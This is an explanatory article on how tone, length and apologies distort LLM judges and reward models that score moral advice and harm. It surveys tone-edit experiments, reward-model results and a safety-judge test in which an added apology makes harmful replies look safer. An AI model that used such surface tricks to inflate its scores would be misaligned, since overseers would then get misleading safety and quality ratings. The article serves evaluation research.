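# How politeness, warmth and sentiment affect automatic scores for ethical quality

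## What an automatic ethical-quality score is and how tone is tested

People who build AI language models need to know whether the models give decent moral advice and refuse to help with harm. Human graders are slow and expensive, so a second language model now does much of the grading. An ethical-quality score is any automatic rating of how morally sound a piece of advice, an action or a reply is. The score should depend on what a reply recommends and why, but it may also depend on the reply's tone. If a kind reply telling a user to own up to a lie scores higher than a curt reply with the same advice, the score is partly measuring tone. Tone could then raise the score of bad advice or lower the score of correct advice.

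### Judges and reward models

A judge is a language model prompted to score, compare or classify another model's reply. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, write its input as P = (I, Q, R), where I is the scoring instructions, Q the question and R the reply. The judge receives all three as one piece of text and generates its verdict as it would any other text. The verdict can be a number on a scale such as 1 to 10, a yes or no, or a choice between two replies, sometimes with a tie allowed (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*). A harm verdict is a verdict on whether a reply is safe, or which of two replies is safer.

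The judge's instructions can leave it more or less freedom in scoring. *MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote about 23,000 criteria, each weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). The judge decides whether a piece of reasoning meets each criterion, which raises the score if the weight is positive and lowers it if negative. The researchers used GPT-oss-120b as the judge because it was almost as accurate as GPT-5 on their test and cost $1.91 to run, compared with $156.12. *D2VBench* (2026), a set of everyday value dilemmas, has an "ethical referee" count how many reasons from a prepared library an answer covers. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), the judge only answers yes or no to whether a piece of moral advice agrees with a given action. Counting criteria presumably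 leaves less room for tone to affect the score than asking for one overall mark out of ten, though the judge still has to decide whether a vague sentence meets a criterion.

A reward model also gives a reply a single number, but it normally works without written scoring instructions. Developers train it on pairs of replies to the same question, one of which people preferred. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give the usual objective:

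loss = −log σ( R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected) )

Here x is the question, R is the reward, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap in favour of the chosen reply. The formula doesn't include people's reasons for choosing that reply, so if they tended to pick the friendlier or longer one, the model can learn to reward friendliness or length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts from open preference datasets in which the chosen reply was longer 56 to 63% of the time.

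Liu and colleagues give an example using three short answers about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model built on Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the reward by only 0.01. Adding a decorative clause to the wrong answer then raised its reward by 0.19, putting it above the correct one.

Developers use these scores to train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust a model so that its replies earn more reward, and the model can learn quirks in the reward as a result. They also use rewards to choose the best of several candidate replies. Judges' scores sometimes serve as training rewards too, and they are used to rank models on public leaderboards and in safety tests.

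### Politeness, warmth, sentiment and bluntness

Studies often test one kind of tone and then get cited for another. Suppose the advice is to apologise to a colleague.

Politeness is wording that softens an imposition or a criticism: "Sorry to raise this, but it might perhaps be worth apologising to her." Warmth acknowledges the reader's feelings and shows goodwill: "That argument clearly hurt, and I hope you two can mend things, so do apologise to her." Sentiment is how positive or negative the emotion in a text is, whoever it addresses: "Apologise to her, and what a bright and joyful day that will be!" Blunt advice states its conclusion without softening it or acknowledging feelings: "Apologise to her."

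Politeness, warmth and positive sentiment can easily occur without one another. A bank's letter refusing a loan is polite without being warm. A friend who says "this is dreadful, I'm so sorry" is warm, but the sentiment is bleak. Ye and colleagues give an example of a sentiment edit in which a sum comes with the remark that it "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality". The remark is gloomy but not rude or cold to anybody, so a judge's reaction to it is weak evidence of how the judge would react to blunt moral advice.

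Politeness itself takes several forms. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the classic scheme of the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. In this scheme, a speaker can be blunt ("bald on-record"), affirm the listener (positive politeness, which is close to warmth), minimise the imposition (negative politeness), or hint (off-record).

Warmth also needs to be separated from sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts warrant. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores the two separately. A reply passes on warmth if it acknowledges what the user shared, even briefly or while disagreeing. For example, "Protecting a newborn during flu season is stressful" acknowledges the user's situation, while "You are an incredible parent" makes a claim about the user that may be false.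 The benchmark also distinguishes politeness from evasion, so a polite reply fails for lack of clarity only if it obscures its conclusion.

Some work on politeness varies the tone of the prompt, so it doesn't show whether a judge gives polite replies higher scores. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) varies the tone of the judge's instructions and finds a structured effect in only one judge, a DeepSeek model, which grew stricter at both extremes of tone. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) varies the tone of the user's question and measures how often a model answers correctly.

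### The tone-edit test

Comparing the average scores of warm and cold replies does not isolate the effect of tone, because the two groups may differ in other ways. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the negative texts in a collection also happen to have more typos, the comparison attributes the effect of the typos to sentiment. A judge could then appear to have a strong preference about sentiment even if sentiment had no effect on its scores.

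A tone edit gets around this. It is a change to a text meant to alter its tone and leave its content as it was. The test runs as follows:

1. Take a question and a reply to it.
2. Rewrite the reply so that only the tone differs, by hand or with a language model. One instruction that Reber and colleagues use is "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change nothing else."
3. Give both versions to the same judge with the same instructions. If the judge compares pairs, show each pair in both orders, since many judges favour whichever reply comes first, or second.
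4. Give the judge the original again, untouched, to see how much its verdicts wander on their own.
5. Compare the results over many replies.

The tone effect is the change in score or verdict that the edit produces. Warming a cold reply may raise the score by more or less than cooling a warm one lowers it, and Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately.

Researchers report the effect in several ways. In the table, dᵢ is the edited reply's score minus the original's, for item i.

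| Measure | Formula | Value if tone has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score shift | sum of all dᵢ ÷ number of items | 0 |
| Cohen's d (paired) | mean of dᵢ ÷ standard deviation of dᵢ | 0 |
| Robustness rate | verdicts unchanged after the edit ÷ all verdicts | about 1 minus the noise floor |
| Net win rate | 100 × (wins for edited copy − wins for original) ÷ all pairs | 0 |
| Flip rate | initially correct verdicts that change ÷ initially correct verdicts | about the noise floor |
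| Noise floor | verdicts that change on an identical rerun ÷ all verdicts | not applicable |

The mean shift is the easiest measure to read, but half a point is a bigger change on a five-point scale than on a hundred-point one. Cohen's d removes the units, but it can make a small shift look large. If replies gain 0.3 points on average and the standard deviation of the gains is also 0.3, then d is 1, which is large by convention.

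The robustness rate doesn't show which version a judge favours. A judge that changes a tenth of its verdicts might favour the warm version in all of those cases or in only half. Net win rate measures the direction of the preference. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, calculate it by pairing a reply with an edited copy of itself and asking the judge which is safer, when the right answer is always a tie. The scale runs from −100 to +100. Zero can mean that the judge called every pair a tie, or that it wrongly picked each version equally often.

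Flip rates from different papers may not be comparable because papers define them differently. The definition in the table counts only verdicts that were correct to begin with. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts any departure from the judge's own verdict on the clean text, which measures stability, not correctness.

The noise floor, meaning how much a judge's results vary on identical inputs, most often separates a real effect from an apparent one. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero, which should make outputs repeatable. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, and the least stable judge reached nearly 10%. Averages hide much of this variation. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an unchanged rerun moved the overall score by about one point but changed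 the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. A shift in the mean can therefore be detectable even with a noisy judge, but a flip rate means little unless it is compared with the rate from unchanged reruns.

When Ye and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo which model had written each answer, for example, this had no detectable effect on its verdicts. Its robustness rate was 0.858, almost the same as the 0.856 rate at which it repeated its own verdicts on the same data with nothing changed. Without that comparison, 0.858 would look like a bias affecting one verdict in seven. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for auditing judges, includes this check by running every original item repeatedly before any edit.

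### What spoils a tone edit

Warm replies are usually longer. On benchmarks that count the criteria an answer meets, a longer answer has more chances to meet one, so *MoReBench* also reports a score scaled down in proportion to average length. Length can also count against a reply. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant padded replies without changing their meaning, seven of their 11 safety judges, all from 2024 or earlier, tended to favour the shorter version. Because the direction of the bias can't be assumed, it is safest to match the replies' lengths. Pulipaka and colleagues kept both replies in one of their comparisons between 90 and 140 words.

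An edit can also add a new claim. To test whether apologies make a reply look safer, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant began harmful replies with a sentence that apologises and says the chatbot cannot respond, but kept the harmful text in full. A judge may favour this version because of the apology or because of the stated refusal, and the test does not separate the two effects.

Rewriting a text to change its tone may also change its content. When Reber and colleagues turned negative film reviews into positive ones, "the worst movie" became "the best movie", which changed the reviewer's opinion as well as the sentiment. They also found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos while it rewrites, whatever the instruction, so they rewrite each text twice to cancel out such side effects. To vary politeness, Li and colleagues had a DeepSeek model rewrite remarks from a party game in the four Brown and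 Levinson styles, with automatic checks on meaning. Two researchers then judged 49 of the rewrites without knowing the intended style, and both considered the meaning intact in only 63%. For the hinting style the figure was 8%. The two researchers agreed poorly about meaning, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the problem is real for moral advice. Changing "you must tell her" to "you might consider telling her" makes the advice more polite but also less firm.

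### Four replies to one question

A judge that gave every reply a seven would pass any test that only checks whether scores stay the same when the tone changes. This is why *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests for judges, combines edits that should not change a score with edits that should. For moral advice, the natural way to do both is to write each conclusion in each tone.

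Take an invented question: "I scraped my neighbour's parked car last night. Nobody saw, and money is short this month. Can I just say nothing?" The right conclusion is "Tell your neighbour and offer to pay for the repair." The wrong one is "Say nothing and let your neighbour pay for the repair." Each can follow a warm opening ("That sounds like a stressful night, and I can see why money worries you") or a flat one of the same length ("You scraped a parked car, nobody saw it, and money is short this month"). The flat opening only repeats what the user said, so it matches the length without adding a claim. A judge then scores the four replies out of ten. These scores are invented too:

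| | Warm | Blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Wrong conclusion | 7.0 | 4.0 |

Across each row, warmth adds 2.5 points to the right advice and 3.0 to the wrong advice, an average tone effect of 2.75. Down each column, being right adds 2.0 points among the warm replies and 2.5 among the blunt ones, an average content effect of 2.25. This judge ranks replies of the same tone correctly, so a researcher who compared only those would find nothing wrong. However, it gives 7.0 to the warm reply that tells the user to keep quiet and only 6.5 to the blunt reply that tells the user to own up.

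That half-point is the average tone effect minus the average content effect, and the same arithmetic works for any four scores in such a table. A warm wrong reply scores higher than a blunt right one exactly when tone moves the score more than content does. If being right raised the score by five points, a tone effect of 2.75 would not put the warm wrong reply ahead. The tone effect might still be a fault, though some people hold that tone is part of what makes advice good.

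*RM-Bench* applies the same idea to reward models, with length and formatting in place of warmth. It crosses three styles of correct reply with three styles of incorrect reply, and its "hard accuracy" is the share of pairs in which the model scores a plainer correct reply above a longer or better-formatted wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on Gemma 2 9B in 2026 and measured 87.6% accuracy when the correct reply was longer or better formatted, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the wrong reply was longer or better formatted.

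For advice on personal and moral problems, Pulipaka and colleagues come close to the four-reply design. They had GPT-5.6-Luna answer 50 such prompts with the warranted conclusion delivered in five ways, including warmly and coldly, and with a wrong reply that flattered and endorsed the user. They did not include a cold reply with the wrong conclusion, so it is impossible to tell how much the conclusion affects the score when the delivery is cold.

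## General answers rewritten with a different emotional tone

Answers to mathematics and science questions provide a baseline for measuring how emotional tone affects verdicts on moral advice. Tone should matter little to a judge of these answers, because few people who ask such questions need comfort. If it changes the verdicts anyway, it may well do so for moral advice, where the reader's feelings are part of the subject.

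### Choosing between a calm answer and an emotional one

In 2024 Ye and colleagues tested this with 300 questions from the mathematics collections GSM8K and MATH and 200 from ScienceQA, a set of school questions. For each question GPT-4 Turbo wrote a better answer and a worse one. Its instructions required both to be correct, complete and about equally long, but the worse one had to be less clear, less coherent and less satisfying to the user.

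A language model then rewrote one of the two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, while trying to keep the content, length and conclusion the same, as instructed. (The researchers name GPT-4o as the rewriter in one place and GPT-4 Turbo in another.) Six judges compared each pair before and after the edit and could not call a tie. Their instructions listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail as things to consider, but didn't mention tone.

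The table gives the robustness rate, in per cent, when the better answer was rewritten with each emotional tone. The last column gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the judge evaluated an unchanged pair again.

| Judge (2024 versions) | Cheerful | Sad | Angry | Fearful | Unchanged pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 65.9 | 63.9 | 63.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.2 | 27.1 | 36.6 | 25.4 | 99.0 |
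| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 34.3 | 24.3 | 35.5 | 99.8 |
| GLM-4 | 77.0 | 30.6 | 38.0 | 27.1 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.9 | 25.9 | 25.6 | 26.0 | 99.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 72.6 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 23.8 | 99.4 |

A sad, angry or fearful tone changed more than 60% of the verdicts of every judge except GPT-3.5 Turbo, far above the noise floor of 3% or less for every judge. Accuracy generally fell too, so the changed verdicts mostly went from the better answer to the worse one.

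Ye and colleagues single out fear as the most damaging emotion, but the differences are small. Averaged over the six judges, 34% of verdicts stayed the same when an answer was rewritten to sound fearful, compared with 36% when it was rewritten to sound sad or angry. The order also depends on the judge. Anger did the most damage with GPT-4o but the least of the three negative emotions with GPT-4 Turbo.

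Cheerfulness did less harm, but making the better answer cheerful still changed between a fifth and two fifths of verdicts. When the worse answer was made cheerful instead, between 87% and 98% of verdicts stayed the same. If the judges had favoured cheerfulness, many more of these verdicts should have switched to the worse answer. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, making the worse answer cheerful changed 2.4% of verdicts, while making the better answer cheerful changed 39%. These judges therefore showed no sign of favouring cheerfulness in mathematics and science answers.

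The study's headline figures average out this difference. Ye and colleagues report one sentiment score per judge, from 65% to 80%, averaged over all four emotions and over edits to both the better and the worse answer. These scores are much lower than those for length, where 88% to 98% of verdicts stayed the same, but the two aren't directly comparable because the length test padded only the worse answer. When the tone of the worse answer was changed, 87% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same, so tone and length had similar effects on comparable edits. The results don't show how padding the better answer would have affected verdicts.

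In one printed example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged two answers to whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". It first chose a plain explanation over a jokey one that compared words to friends at a party. The rewriter then made the plain explanation angry, ending it with "Get it right!" This time Claude chose the jokey answer. It wrote that the angry one was "more direct and technically precise", but that "the confrontational tone might be off-putting to some users".

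Claude had therefore identified the difference in precision but given tone more weight. It also missed a mistake in the plain answer, which is right that "laughter" isn't on the page but wrong that the word comes after "litter". It comes before "lever". Claude praised this explanation both times.

"Get it right!" insults the reader, which makes the edit rude as well as angry. Blunt advice such as "Apologise to her" need not be insulting, so a judge could penalise the angry dictionary answer without penalising blunt advice.

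A changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake about quality. Both answers in a pair were supposed to be correct, so a reversal doesn't show that the judge preferred a false answer because it was pleasant. The better answer was also better partly because it was clear and satisfying to the user, and an angry or panicky rewrite can make it less so. A judge told to consider helpfulness might reasonably take that into account.

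Ye and colleagues suggest that judges may have inherited the affect heuristic, the human habit of letting feelings guide judgments. A simpler explanation fits the results about as well: judges may mark down strange writing, such as a solution to an arithmetic problem in a frightened tone. A cheerful tone is closer to how chatbots normally talk, which would explain why cheerful answers lost fewer comparisons.

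### Scoring one answer at a time

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked judges to score single answers from 1 to 10 and found that sentiment had almost no effect. They used 4,500 questions, 500 from each of nine benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge, medicine, common sense and social reasoning. Six models wrote the original answers. The researchers made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer for each of seven surface cues.

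The seven judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 12B and two Llama models, all much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Under the standard instructions, the judge had to be very strict and keep scores of 7 and above for truly exceptional answers, which left room for scores to rise as well as fall.

The breakdown by cue is for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, which gave the original answers an average of 5.84.

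| Cue | Favourable edit | Shift | Unfavourable edit | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers | Most rated it highly | −0.46 | Few rated it highly | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | Positively perceived group | −0.19 | Known extremist | −0.94 |
| Citations | Invented reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks | −0.79 |
| Length | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Shorter | −0.60 |
| Revision | Carefully revised | +0.77 | Unreviewed AI output | −0.57 |
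| Source | GPT-4 | +0.01 | GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Sentiment | Scholarly wording | +0.17 | Exasperated wording | −0.07 |

The unfavourable sentiment edit lowered scores by 0.07 points on average, and by no more than 0.11 on any benchmark. The average drop was roughly a twentieth of the standard deviation of individual scores, which was about 1.5. A note saying that few reviewers liked the answer lowered scores by more than twenty times as much as the sentiment edit.

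For the favourable edit, Xu and colleagues had a language model add "objective, neutral, and scholarly terms". This raised scores by between 0.02 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and 0.34 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The edit added no cheerfulness, so cheerfulness does not explain the higher scores.

The paper's example is an answer about a man lying on moss in a forest and looking up at the trees. In the favourable version he is "situated" on the moss, and the moss and trees are "taxonomically associated with a forest biome". The result therefore shows how academic vocabulary affects a score, and can't show whether a cheerful or warm answer would score higher or lower. The academic wording adds around 0.3 points on three of the benchmarks that depend most on factual knowledge and next to nothing on GSM8K, as one would expect if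 the judge treated such wording as a sign of knowledge.

The unfavourable edit does carry negative emotion. In the same example, it adds a question about how this could be any clearer and describes the moss as "wretched" and the forest as "miserable", but keeps the same conclusion. Because the edit combines impatience with the reader and gloom about the scenery, its small effect is some evidence that neither affects Llama 3.1 8B much.

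The penalty for an exasperated tone could be larger than measured, because length may have offset part of it. The exasperated answer has 37 words and the original has 28, and this judge gave slightly longer answers an extra 0.16 points. If most exasperated versions were also longer, the true penalty could be two or three times the measured one, though still small.

Shortening an answer lowered its score by 0.60 points, more than eight times as much as making it sound exasperated did. Blunt advice tends to be short, so a judge like this one might mark it down for being short rather than cold.

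Xu and colleagues also had graduate students in computer science compare 250 sentiment edits with their originals, with three students rating each pair on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. Overall quality averaged 2.97, and the students rated the edited answer worse about 5% of the time. These ratings largely match the small judge's scores, which also changed little with the wording. Ye and colleagues report no such ratings for their emotional edits, so it is unclear how many of the angry and fearful answers people would also have rejected.

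The experiment has a possible flaw that would affect every row of the table. Xu and colleagues describe the judge's input as a question and an answer, but their printed prompt templates have a space only for the answer. Without the question, the judge would have had little basis for deciding whether "the answer is (B)" was correct. It would have had to rely on surface cues such as citations and reviewers' opinions, which could make the effects of those cues larger than in ordinary use.

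#### What happens inside the judge

Xu and colleagues mostly studied what happens inside the judge when a cue changes its score. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. They recorded the hidden states for original and edited answers and looked for a direction that separated the two.

They then added the direction for an unfavourable cue to the judge's internal activations while it read an unedited answer, which lowered the answer's score. Subtracting the direction while the judge read an edited answer moved the score back towards its original level. Random directions of the same size moved scores roughly a sixth to an eleventh as much. This is good evidence that the directions influence scores and do not merely accompany them, though other processes in the judge may also produce the same effect.

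The researchers steered the five unfavourable cues with the largest effects and the favourable claim of careful revision, but not sentiment. To find a direction, they used only answers whose scores had moved by at least two points, and an edit that lowers scores by 0.07 points on average probably produces few such answers. So the experiment doesn't show whether judges have an internal direction for emotional tone that affects their scores.

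A judge's hidden states can reflect a change of wording that doesn't affect its score. A classifier trained on those states could distinguish unfavourably edited answers from originals almost perfectly, including many edited answers whose scores had not changed. Predicting which answers would lose points was harder.

### Why verdicts flip when scores barely move

The same tone can change most of the verdicts in one experiment and lower scores by only 0.07 points in another, partly because the experiments use different kinds of verdict. When a judge has to choose between two answers, a tone edit reverses the choice whenever the penalty is larger than the gap between them.

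In an invented example, two answers would score 6.2 and 6.0 on their own, but an angry tone lowers the better one's score by 0.3 points and puts it behind. If all 500 pairs were this close, the same penalty would reverse all 500 choices, while a single-answer test would report a shift of 0.3 on a ten-point scale. The same judge would therefore look very unreliable in the paired test and almost unaffected by tone in the single-answer test.

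High consistency on unchanged pairs doesn't rule this out, because a judge can make the same choice every time based on a slight difference. Ye and colleagues found that biases in general had more effect on their human preference data than on the mathematics and science questions, and they suggest this is because the preference data contained pairs of more similar quality.

Still, close pairs can't be the whole explanation. A penalty of 0.07 points would reverse most choices only if nearly all the pairs were almost tied, but GPT-4 Turbo had written each pair to differ in clarity and coherence. The edits were also different. Ye and colleagues had the whole answer rewritten in an emotional voice, while the example from Xu and colleagues adds a few gloomy adjectives and an impatient opening to an ordinary answer. Reading two answers side by side may also draw attention to tone, because an irritable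 answer looks more irritable beside a calm one.

The effect of tone also varied between judges. In the forced choices, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least capable of the OpenAI judges and also the least affected by sad, angry and fearful wording, so perhaps tone affects weaker judges less. *Inside the Unfair Judge* breaks down its sentiment figures by cue only for a model with 8 billion parameters. But when Xu and colleagues averaged all seven unfavourable cues, GPT-4.1 took off 0.36 points and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B took off 0.85. That average mixes tone with reviewers' opinions and extremist authors, so it doesn't show whether stronger judges are more sensitive to emotion.

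The instructions given to a judge can also change the size of a penalty. GPT-4.1 took off 0.36 points for the seven cues together when told to be strict, but 0.75 when told to be fair. Its average score for the original answers was 5.27 under the strict instructions and 8.46 under the fair ones. A shift in points from one study therefore can't be applied directly to another with a different prompt, even for the same judge.

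### Positive and negative replies in reward models

Reward models produce a score with no explanation, so researchers who want to know whether the models favour positive sentiment have to vary the text and compare the scores. RATE, a method from Reber and colleagues, rewrites the text twice to avoid counting the rewriter's unintended changes as effects of tone.

The quantity they want is the average of

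R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)

where x is the question, R is the reward, y₁ is a positive version of the reply and y₀ is a negative version that is identical in every other respect. In practice nobody has such a pair, because the rewriter changes other things along with the tone.

Let Re(y, 0) stand for reply y rewritten to be negative, and Re(y, 1) for the same reply rewritten to be positive. For a reply that starts out positive, the obvious estimate uses one rewrite:

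single = R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

Reber and colleagues replace the original with a version that has gone through the rewriter twice, first to negative and then back to positive:

double = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

The reason this helps becomes clear if the reward is split into two parts that add up: T for the tone and everything the rewriter leaves alone, and S for things the rewriter may change by accident, such as typos. The two estimates then become

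single = (T₁ − T₀) + (S of the original − S of the rewrite)

double = (T₁ − T₀) + (S of the second rewrite − S of the first rewrite)

Both estimates contain the tone effect, T₁ − T₀. In the single estimate, the remaining bracket compares a text the rewriter has tidied with one it hasn't, which adds the effect of tidying to the result. In the double estimate, both texts have been through the rewriter, so over many replies the two values of S average out to the same number and the bracket vanishes. For replies that start out negative, the method works in the opposite direction, and the final estimate averages over both groups.

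Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect its reward. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these, with typos in 30% of its words, received a reward of −7.6. The reward rose to −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a consonant and, without being asked, fixed the typos. It stayed at −5.6 after a second rewrite restored the opening vowel.

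The single estimate for this review is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. The double estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Over the whole collection, as the researchers added more typos, the double estimate stayed near zero while the single estimate moved further away from zero.

For sentiment, they applied the method to IMDB film reviews and to chatbot replies from HH-RLHF, a collection in which people had chosen between pairs of replies. Across the open reward models they tested, the double rewrite gave larger sentiment effects than simply comparing the average rewards of positive and negative texts, so the simple comparison alone would have underestimated how much these models respond to sentiment. For length, complexity and helpfulness, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than the double rewrite.

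The published sample replies from HH-RLHF illustrate these averages. The rewards in the table come from ArmoRM, one of the models tested. The gap is the reward for the positive rewrite minus the reward for the negative one, calculated before rounding.

| Reply | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation tips | 0.101 | 0.100 (positive) | 0.092 (negative) | 0.008 |
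| Asking what "task rabbit" means | 0.077 | 0.108 (positive) | 0.094 (negative) | 0.014 |
| Bouillabaisse as a seafood soup | 0.100 | 0.102 (positive) | 0.051 (negative) | 0.052 |
| Uses of a criminal justice degree | 0.107 | 0.039 (negative) | 0.109 (positive) | 0.070 |

The edit to the relaxation tips changed almost only the tone. "It's great to try" became "It's frustrating to try", and the reward fell by 0.008.

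The "task rabbit" reply shows how the double rewrite corrects for unintended changes. The original reply asked the user to explain the term. When GPT-4o made the reply positive, it answered the question instead, and the reward rose by 0.031. The second rewrite made the text negative again but kept the answer, so the double-rewrite estimate of the effect of positive sentiment is only 0.014. Answering the question therefore accounted for more than half of the original increase.

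The method fails on the degree reply. To make it negative, GPT-4o changed what a graduate "is able to" do into what a graduate is "unable to" do, which made the reply false. The reward fell by more than half, then recovered when the second rewrite reversed the statement again. Rewriting twice can't remove this error, because the method assumes that side effects are equally likely in both directions and this one occurs only in the negative version. The bouillabaisse reply has a milder form of the same problem, since calling the soup a "disappointing" example undermines the reply's suggestion.

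In nine of the ten printed replies, the positive rewrite scored at least as high as the negative one, with an average gap of 0.020. Without the replies about the degree and the bouillabaisse, the average gap is 0.010. The original replies scored between 0.048 and 0.109, so even a gap of 0.010 is noticeable. Ten replies are far too few for an estimate, but they suggest that a good part of the measured preference for positive sentiment could be a preference for replies that don't contradict themselves.

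Rewriting an answer in a different tone can change its meaning, and this problem would be worse for moral advice than for general answers. A rewriter told to make "You should confess" sound negative might produce "Sadly, you should confess" or "Confessing will only make things worse". The second changes the advice, so a reward model ought to score it differently.

Neutral replies pose a different problem because they have no sentiment to reverse. When a chatbot asked whether a user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares, two rewrites turned this into a question about folding them "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues treat such cases as a sign that sentiment is poorly defined for that text. Most mathematics answers are also neutral, so the emotional edits made by Ye and colleagues add sentiment instead of reversing it.

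The two studies' results are compatible, despite an apparent conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Reber and colleagues compared positive text with negative text, and reward models tended to score the positive text higher. Ye and colleagues compared emotional text with calm text, and judges chose against cheerful answers. In the forced choices, calm answers did best, cheerful ones came next, and sad, angry and fearful ones did worst, so comparing only the cheerful answers with the sad ones would have put positive sentiment ahead there as well. The results leave open whether a reward model would prefer a cheerful reply to a neutral one.

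### Style against stated values

All the edits described so far concern sentiment, and none adds warmth towards the user. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges and reward models can pick the reply that a particular user would want. Its four styles are warmth, length, reading difficulty and confidence.

The researchers began with 24 questions that people had put to chatbots, such as whether family is important. GPT-4o wrote two replies to each, taking opposite sides of a value question, and then rewrote them in different styles, including warm and cold. The researchers also built 288 user profiles. Each combined a set of values, drawn from real answers to the World Values Survey, with a preference within each pair of styles, such as warm over cold. A judge received a question, a profile and two replies, and had to choose the reply that suited the user. This design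 separates a reply's content from its style, because the reply that matches the user's values can come in either the preferred or the unwanted style.

Ghate and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as judges, along with two Skywork reward models with 8 billion parameters each. The best performer chose the intended reply 42% of the time with no profile and about 75% of the time with the full profile. When the profile contained only the one value and the one style that mattered for the question, accuracy was above 99%. That last figure is partly a result of the design, because the study kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had scored perfectly under those conditions. The drop to 75% is still informative, because it came from adding about 200 other statements of the user's values and the other style preferences. The models could recognise the right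 reply but had trouble finding the relevant part of the profile.

Models given explicit information about a user's values and preferred style tended to follow the style when the two pointed to different replies. Among results on general questions, this is the closest to the worry that a judge of moral advice might choose a reply for its manner and overlook what it recommends.

However, following a stated preference for warmth is different from favoring warmth in general. In half of the style profiles the preferred style was cold, so a judge that followed style chose the colder reply. The rejected reply was not morally wrong either; it only matched the user's values better. When the prompt did not say whether values or style took priority, the researchers counted the value match as correct by convention, but a user who cared more about tone might have agreed with the judge.

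Ghate and colleagues report that, without a profile, the models lean strongly towards secular values and prefer long, confident replies. Warmth isn't among the default preferences they single out, and their general finding that style outweighs values doesn't separate warmth from the other three styles. Confidence and length may matter more for blunt advice. "Apologise to her" is confident but short, so with these defaults its confidence would tend to raise its score and its brevity to lower it, apart from any effect of its lack of warmth.

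## Apologies and polite phrases in harm judgments

Instructions for a crime are as dangerous with an apology as without one, so a polite phrase shouldn't make a judge rate them as safer. Letting tone affect the score is easier to defend when the judge is rating a mathematics answer, because an angry tone can make the answer less useful.

### Eleven judges and two tests

In March 2025 Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant published a test of whether apologies and polite phrases affect automatic judgments of harm. Specialist safety annotators wrote 576 prompts, and five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, produced 2,303 pairs of replies. Half of the pairs (1,152) concern child sexual abuse material. The rest cover sexually explicit content (484), toxic language (428), misinformation (131) and self-harm (108), so some kinds of harm count for far more than others in the overall results.

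The judges had to say which of two replies was safer, or call a tie. Two of the edits added a polite phrase and left the rest of the reply unchanged. One added an apology at the start ("I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this."), and the other added a friendly offer at the end ("Is there anything else I can help you with?").

In the copy test, each judge compared a reply with an edited copy of itself, so the net win rate should be 0. In the two-model test, each judge compared replies from two models, and the researchers recorded how often each model won. They then added the phrase to every reply from one model and measured how much its win rate changed. They repeated this with the other model and averaged the two changes. In both tests, the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

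Positive numbers in the table favour the added phrase. The last column gives each judge's noise floor on the unedited pairs.

| Judge (2023–24 versions) | Apology, copy test | Apology, two-model test | Closing offer, copy test | Closing offer, two-model test | Changed on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −14 | 0 | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | 0 | 0 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | +2 | 0 | 1.6% |
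| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | +10 | +1 | 0.9% |
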